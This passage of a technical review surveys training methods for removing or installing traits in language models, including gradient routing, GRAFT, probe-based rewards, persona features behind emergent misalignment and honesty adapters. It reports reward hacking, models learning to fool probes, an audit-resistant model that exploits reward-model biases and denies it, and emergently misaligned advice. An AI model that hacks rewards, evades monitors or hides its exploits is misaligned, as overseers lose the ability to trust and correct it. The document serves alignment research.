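This is weak evidence that the direction itself caused the fall in hacking. With the starting points reversed, the finished model still hacked at a rate of only 0.22 and solved 15% of the problems. The training runs lasted 30 steps with about 32 attempts each, and the held-out tests used 32 prompts, so such small differences could easily be due to chance. Much of the fall may come from deleting half of what the model had learned. The method also still requires judgment, because someone has to decide which solution in each pair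 is the cheat, but it reduces the number of judgments from thousands to about 20.

### Choosing what each example teaches

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* sets out a more ambitious plan, called intentional design. The company works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, and wants to use it to control what a model learns from each training example.

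In the essay's main example, a model trains on math solutions written in the voice of a pirate. It gets better at math and also starts to talk like a pirate. A sparse autoencoder splits the model's activations into many directions, which another model can label with terms such as "pirate speech". Comparing the gradient with each direction shows which ones the text would strengthen. The developer could then accept the math and decline the pirate speech.

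The simplest way to decline it would be to subtract the unwanted part of the gradient:

g′ = g − (g·v)v

Here g is the gradient and v is the pirate direction, scaled to length one. Goodfire says this eventually fails. Pirate speech still lowers the loss on the text, so the network learns another way to produce it that doesn't use v. Gradient routing avoids the conflict by letting the network learn pirate speech in a part of itself that the developer will delete. Goodfire lists gradient routing among its inspirations and says it has algorithms that can select what a model learns, but the essay doesn't explain how they work.

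The plan still requires someone to decide which lessons are unwanted and to trust that the labels on the directions are accurate. Goodfire imagines a language model making these decisions for every example, guided by a written constitution. The language model would judge what the model in training is about to learn from an example instead of what that model later does. Whether such judgments would be more reliable is an open question, and Goodfire has an interest in the answer because it was founded to develop and apply interpretability.

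The published result the essay cites is narrower. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to reduce false claims in long answers from Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open-weight Google model. Two probes find claims that are probably false. The model then keeps, retracts or corrects each one, and other probes score the retractions and corrections.

These scoring probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the new text. If they read the model being trained, that model could earn reward by changing its activations without fixing the error. With the frozen copy, only the text can change the score. The model being trained might still find wording that misleads the probes, so the original model also judges whether the text is readable and on topic, and the reward depends partly on that judgment.

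The system reduced false claims by 58%. The trained model writing by itself accounted for 10 percentage points of this, and the corrections themselves accounted for another 13. The remaining 35 came from inserting the corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the model more careful in the sentences that followed. The untrained model, with the same monitoring and inserted corrections, achieved a reduction of about 30%. Training barely changed the number of claims per answer (63.6 before, 63.4 after), so the trained model did not improve by saying less.

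After 360 training steps, the probes still ranked corrections well, even when they read the trained model's own activations. This is encouraging because many researchers expect a model to learn to fool any probe it trains against. Prasad and colleagues say further optimization might change the result.

This approach still relies on graded behavior. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, labeled the claims and corrections used to train the probes, and it also graded the final results. The probes mainly made grading cheaper. Rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 if Gemini had graded every attempt.

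Goodfire's essay also addresses an objection to the whole approach, that interpretability tools used in training may no longer provide an independent check on the finished model. Goodfire suggests training with tools that use few resources and testing with different, more resource-intensive ones, such as AI agents that investigate a model at length. It acknowledges that this solution is hypothetical and that tools built on the same assumptions about how networks store information could miss the same problems. One proposed experiment is to train a model against a single detector, then measure how much worse the other detectors become at catching the remaining bad behavior.

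### When nobody can judge the output

All of these methods become harder to use once a model does work that people can't evaluate. Ward and colleagues knew GRAFT's true hacking rate in the number game only because they had built a hidden test. A developer who needs GRAFT because the reward is unreliable won't have such a test.

The most practical suggestion is to take the judgments from easier cases. Ward and colleagues propose that a developer could verify that some easier environments contain no hacks and use those for anchor training. They compare this with weak-to-strong generalization, a line of research on whether a strong model can learn well from a weaker supervisor. Labels could also come from easier cases. A monitor would flag cheating on short programs that people can check, and the developer would rely on the forget adapter to absorb similar cheating on projects too long for people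 to check.

For that to work, cheating on hard tasks has to use much of what the forget adapter learned from easy ones. There is little evidence on this so far. Roland and colleagues removed half of their labels at random, and in the terminal experiment Ward and colleagues labeled a random fifth of the hacks. Ward and colleagues point out that realistic labeling errors depend on context. Labels are most likely to be missing from the examples that are hardest to judge, which may also be the least like the labeled ones. The labeling in the small reinforcement learning tasks did have systematic blind spots, but the flagged and unflagged hacks often differed by a single word.

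False positives could be as damaging as missed hacks. If a monitor flags an honest attempt, only the forget adapter learns from it, and the developer later deletes what it learned. Ward and colleagues varied how many hacks the monitor caught but did not test what happens when it flags honest work. Shilov and colleagues varied both kinds of error, but only for removing Spanish from a small bilingual model. They also kept a tenth of the English text correctly labeled, so the retained part always had clean text to learn from. They cite a real classifier for hazardous biology that catches 98% of its targets, but only 44% of what it flags is hazardous.

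False alarms matter most when hacks are rare. At the start of the number game, the model hacked in 4.7% of attempts. A monitor that caught every hack but also flagged 5% of honest attempts would send about as many honest attempts as hacks to the forget adapter. If those false alarms were random, the retain adapter would still train on plenty of similar work. If they fell mainly on unusual but honest solutions to hard problems, the forget adapter would specialize in those solutions, and absorption could then draw learning from the unflagged ones into it too. Deleting the forget adapter would remove some of the model's best problem-solving along with the cheating, and a developer who couldn't judge those solutions might not notice.

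## Could these methods install good values as well as remove bad traits?

GRAFT and the earlier gridworld experiment both end with a deletion. To delete a trait, a developer needs examples of it and a network that keeps it separate enough from everything else. The developer doesn't have to specify what the model should do instead, because the rest of the network still produces behavior. Installing a value also requires a training target, such as a text or a reward, that defines honesty or kindness. The value then has to guide the model's choices in situations that the training didn't include.

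The mask in gradient routing determines only where in the network learning happens, so it doesn't provide a target for what to learn. If a developer routes the gradients from honest answers into a module, the module learns to imitate those answers, just as a whole network would in supervised fine-tuning.

*Selective modularity*, a 2025 research agenda from members of the team that introduced gradient routing, points out that removal is also easier to check. If determined retraining fails to restore a model's knowledge of virology, the developer has good reason to think that users won't recover it either. The agenda notes that no such test can confirm some properties, such as good generalization, without further assumptions. Retraining reveals little about a model's values, because a few thousand examples can turn a well-behaved model malicious.

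### How small can a broad trait be?

That weakness is also the best evidence that a few weights can control a broad trait. In emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and others reported this in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, reports the same effect after training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. For example, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

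Two studies from the same year looked for the smallest change that would do this. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner and others found the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, and with adapters as small as one rank-one LoRA on a single weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, such an adapter has 8,192 numbers. A 14-billion-parameter model in their experiments could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining coherent 99% of the time. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo and others computed a steering vector from misaligned and aligned answers. Adding it to the aligned model made that model misaligned, and removing it from many different misaligned models made them behave better.

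Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to search for such directions. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity on the test questions had risen most after fine-tuning, then turned each up in the original GPT-4o. The feature that most strongly controlled misalignment is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

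Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search on four open-weight models. In Gemma 3 27B, turning up a single feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on harmful advice. In Qwen2.5-7B, the most effective feature produced them only 16% of the time. Of 126 features the researchers picked for their apparent meaning, 25 caused coherent misalignment, while randomly chosen features almost never did.

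The trait is compact but probably spans more than one direction. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that most of the harmful direction in Qwen3.5-27B lies in a space of few dimensions, yet misalignment grew as the researchers kept more of those dimensions. Different features also cause different kinds of harm. In GPT-4o, the toxic persona increased illegal suggestions but not factual errors, whereas a sarcasm feature increased factual errors.

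Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) give reasons for caution in *An Emergent Mirage*. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in alternating phases on risky and sound financial advice, using either a rank-one or a rank-32 adapter. The model became misaligned, recovered within 40 examples of sound advice, and then seemed immune to further risky advice. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and a second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again. They also looked for the sudden turn in the adapter's direction that Turner and others had linked to the onset of misalignment. It appeared in the first phase but not in the later ones, so it is an unreliable sign of what the model will do.

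The percentages come from a narrow test. Vetter et al. and Rao et al. both asked eight open-ended questions many times and had GPT-4o-mini judge the answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the measured rate can change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers. The contrast between chosen and random features is more trustworthy than any single rate.

### Why a switch need not contain the trait

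A rank-one adapter adds a matrix baᵀ to the original weights. For an input x, the change in the output is

baᵀx = (aᵀx)b

The adapter can only push the activations along one fixed direction, b, with a strength, aᵀx, that depends on the input. It is too small to hold knowledge of banks or a view about when a lie is useful, so whatever a misaligned model writes about crime must come from the billions of weights that the adapter did not change.

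Larger adapters can work in the same way. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3 12B to consistently choose either risky or safe options, without labelling which was which. They recorded what a rank-64 adapter in one layer added to the activations at 40 token positions, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage. Nearly all the additions lay along one line. A single steering vector, trained from scratch, was as effective as the adapter at changing how the model described its own attitude to risk. For the model trained to choose safe options, the words closest to the adapter's direction included "cautious" and "lowering".

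A constant vector could even produce conditional behavior. In another task, the model had to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The researchers added the same vector to every prompt, with or without the trigger, and the model still chose correctly almost every time on new examples of the task, so the dependence on the trigger must have come from the rest of the network. They hypothesize that the original model already represents the relevant concept and training only has to find it.

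Two other results fit this account. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used a model's activations on particular questions before narrow fine-tuning to predict how badly it would answer them afterward. Vetter and colleagues found the web documents that most strongly activated the harmful features, many of which were about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents produced little coherent misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same material raised the rate to as much as 10%. One interpretation the researchers offer is that fine-tuning attaches a character from pretraining to the role of the assistant.

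If so, deleting the switch leaves the character in the network, where a prompt or another short round of training might reactivate it. In that case, a small module could also install good values by selecting a decent character that the network already learned in pretraining. But it might help little with a value that human writing seldom portrays, such as an AI system's willingness to accept correction when the system is confident that it is right.

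Training on narrow good data does restore good behavior. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI took the model that had learned to write insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. About 120 examples reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%, but that model still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Earlier training had given these models good behavior to return to, so the result doesn't show that a little good data can create a value from nothing. Rao and colleagues' comparison of answer lengths would be worth repeating here too.

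### A separate place for each motive

*Selective modularity* contains several proposals for doing more than deletion. One starts from a reward that is a sum of terms, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, where the developer can observe some terms only part of the time. Each term would update its own part of the network:

θ ← θ + η Σₖ mₖ ⊙ ∇Jₖ(θ)

Here Jₖ is the expected reward from term k, and the mask mₖ selects the weights it can update. The sign is positive because training raises a reward, whereas it lowers a loss. If each motive stayed in its own module, a developer could strengthen the honesty module without changing the others. Each term still grades behavior, though, and the honesty module would learn any flaw in the honesty reward.

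The agenda also suggested training a language model to hack its reward, confining the reward hacking to one region of the model, and deleting that region. Ward and colleagues later did this with GRAFT. The closest test of separate motives is still Cloud and colleagues' experiment with a gridworld agent, which had only 273,000 parameters.

The obvious difficulty is that different dispositions are entangled because they rely on the same abilities. A model needs some idea of what a person believes both to be honest with them and to deceive them. Helpfulness and harmlessness both depend on predicting an action's consequences. If two reward terms favor better planning, each module may learn part of it, and turning one module down would weaken the model's planning along with the motive. Roland and colleagues concede a similar limit for GRAM.

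The steering-vector experiments offer the best answer to this. A motive can draw on knowledge without storing it, so an honesty module might only need to steer a network that already understands people. Starting with a finished model would help, because the shared skills would exist before routing starts. Studies of refusal training offer modest support. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports that training safety into a LoRA adapter reduces general performance less than training all the weights. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) found that the adapter's changes overlap slightly less with the model's original weights than the changes from full training do. But refusing a dangerous request is much simpler than deciding how frank to be with a grieving person. The effect of a module that relies on knowledge stored elsewhere would also change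 whenever that knowledge changed.

Labeling the data is another problem. The agenda notes that whether a sentence is honest depends partly on what the model believes. The same sentence could therefore be honest from one model and a lie from another, whereas a classifier can label a document as virology once for all models.

The researchers describe supervising a network's internals as cruder than training on behavior. They acknowledge that useful structure may reduce performance too much or may not make models safer. They are also unsure how to define "capability" and "disposition", or whether the distinction will help anyone design better methods.

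### Keeping feedback away from the wrong concepts

A reader of the agenda asked how the work might lead to "positive" alignment, meaning models that are better at doing good when it is hard to work out what is good. The reply was that structure inside a model gives developers more control over how it generalizes from limited feedback. If a developer could separate a model's representations of people from its representations of mathematics, feedback on mathematical research could update only the mathematical part. The model would then be less likely to learn its graders' biases or how to exploit them.

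The reply also proposed leaving out concepts a model would need to learn a bad lesson. A model without situational awareness, for example, wouldn't know that it is an AI system in training. If it happened to manipulate its environment during one attempt and earned more reward than usual, training would make those actions more probable. But without the concept of gaining control over its environment, the model would not learn a general tendency from the episode, which might only add noise.

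Both ideas keep a model from learning the wrong thing from feedback, but it still has to learn the right thing from that feedback. "Noise" may also be too hopeful, since an update that makes certain actions more likely can at least create a narrow habit. Research on emergent misalignment does give the idea some support. If a narrow lesson becomes broad through a character the model already has, the lesson might stay narrow in a model without that character. Vetter and colleagues list removing concepts during fine-tuning among the proposed defenses.

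A capable model might rebuild the missing concept by inferring from its knowledge of computing and its own logs that it is a program under test. For dangerous knowledge, the agenda's answer is much like the one given for GRAM, that developers can more easily monitor a model that has to work things out in its context. For values, a better answer is that the concept only has to be missing while rewards are shaping the model. A deployed model that later realized someone was grading it would have no trained habit of exploiting that fact. Long reinforcement learning runs weaken this protection, because any inference that leads to higher reward also becomes more probable, and the model could then relearn the concept in the weights that the developer keeps.

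A good value may also need the missing concept. The agenda describes a hypothetical physics assistant that knows nothing about human society. Such an assistant would have trouble manipulating people, but it could hardly care how its results affected them. The approach therefore suits a narrow research tool better than a model that has to advise people or act for them.

### Good traits in an adapter

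Another proposal is to distill a disposition into one region of a network. A developer would use a prompt or fine-tuning to make a model show the disposition, collect outputs from this version and the ordinary one, and train a network on both. Only the outputs that show the disposition would update the chosen region. No one appears to have tried this with gradient routing yet, but researchers have used other methods to train desirable traits into removable adapters.

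Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, gave 11 characters to each of three open-weight models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. One character, "flourishing", tells hard truths and puts the good of humanity first. Another, "loving", cares deeply for all living beings. The researchers described each character in about ten first-person statements. A larger model answered prompts in character while the model in training answered them normally, and preference training then made the in-character answers more probable relative to the normal ones. Next, the trained model wrote 10,000 reflections on its character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers fine-tuned it on these. All the training went into LoRA adapters, so removing them restores the original model.

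To test the result, the researchers told a model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without saying which it had chosen. A judge model then identified the trait from its answer. The researchers used 25,000 such answers to rank about 150 traits by how strongly the model preferred them. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 afterward. The trained characters also withstood hostile prompts better than those created with a system prompt or a steering vector.

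This is good evidence that an adapter can hold a consistent character, but much of what the researchers measured is manner. In their example, a user asks where to buy steroids, and every version shown declines, though the characters do so in different ways. The same recipe also produced a "misaligned" character that hides malice in its advice. Whatever was good about the flourishing character came from its written description and the preference data, not from where training stored it.

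Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, trained an adapter to be honest about another part of the same model. The adapter stays off while the model answers, then the developer switches it on to review the answer and pass or fail it. The main test used a version of Llama-3.3-70B that Anthropic had designed to be hard to audit. This model exploited invented biases in a reward model, such as higher scores for answers with population figures, and denied doing so. Without the adapter, it never admitted to the behavior. With the adapter on, it identified 96.6% of the answers that exploited the biases and cleared 95.3% of those that didn't. An ordinary Llama-3.3-70B, which had no inside knowledge of the biases, caught 46.1%.

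Overall accuracy stayed at 96% when the researchers trained the adapter without the four topics closest to reward hacking. This is the strongest sign so far that a good trait in a removable module can generalize beyond its training examples, although the researchers trained each version only once and reported the best of several prompts. However, the adapter is off while the model chooses its answer, so it lets the model report on the choice but can't guide it. A value would have to be active while the model is choosing.

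Both teams used graded behavior to train their models. Maiya and colleagues trained first on comparisons between answers, then on target texts. Dietz and colleagues trained on reviews and verdicts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote after judging the model's answers.

### Would an installed value last?

If a bad trait spreads out of its region during later training, the developer can no longer delete it. Spreading is less of a problem for a good value, which remains in the model even though the developer can no longer adjust it separately. The larger risk for a good value is that later training erases it. The alternating phases that Rao and colleagues ran show that a small adapter can move from one disposition to the other and back.

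A developer could freeze the module's weights, but later training can still cancel its effect. If the module adds a vector b to the activations, another part of the network can learn to add −b. This raises the reward whenever the value lowers it, for instance when admitting that a task failed is rewarded less than falsely claiming success.

The developer could instead remove the module, finish the other training, and put it back, so that nothing in the network would have learned to cancel it. But the network would have changed in the meantime, and the direction b would need to have the same meaning as before. There is some reason to expect that it would, because Wang and colleagues at OpenAI built their autoencoder from GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text, and its features still made sense after fine-tuning. They warn that longer training might require other tools. A value that is missing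 throughout reinforcement learning also can't influence what the model learns there, which may be when the developer needs it most.

### What remains after a deletion?

Deleting a bad motive may leave nothing better in its place, as happened with the gridworld agent. But a language model usually still has the assistant character that earlier training gave it, and removing the unwanted trait may be enough to bring that character back. Vetter and colleagues restored it without any new examples of good conduct. In a Llama model that had learned to give harmful medical advice, they strengthened a feature for the assistant's role, and misaligned answers fell from 23% to 2%. GRAFT also trains the part of the model that the developer keeps, which learns from honest successes while the hacks train another part.

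That reply is only as good as the training behind it. The assistant that reappears was trained on target texts and rewards, so it will still lack whatever it didn't learn from them. The benevolent weight edits in BehaviorBench raised moral accuracy on questions that nobody had edited, but they too began with an answer that someone had chosen, and they may have changed only an answering habit. Routing could still help indirectly. Grading would instill the good value, and a method like GRAFT would keep some of the grader's mistakes out of it.
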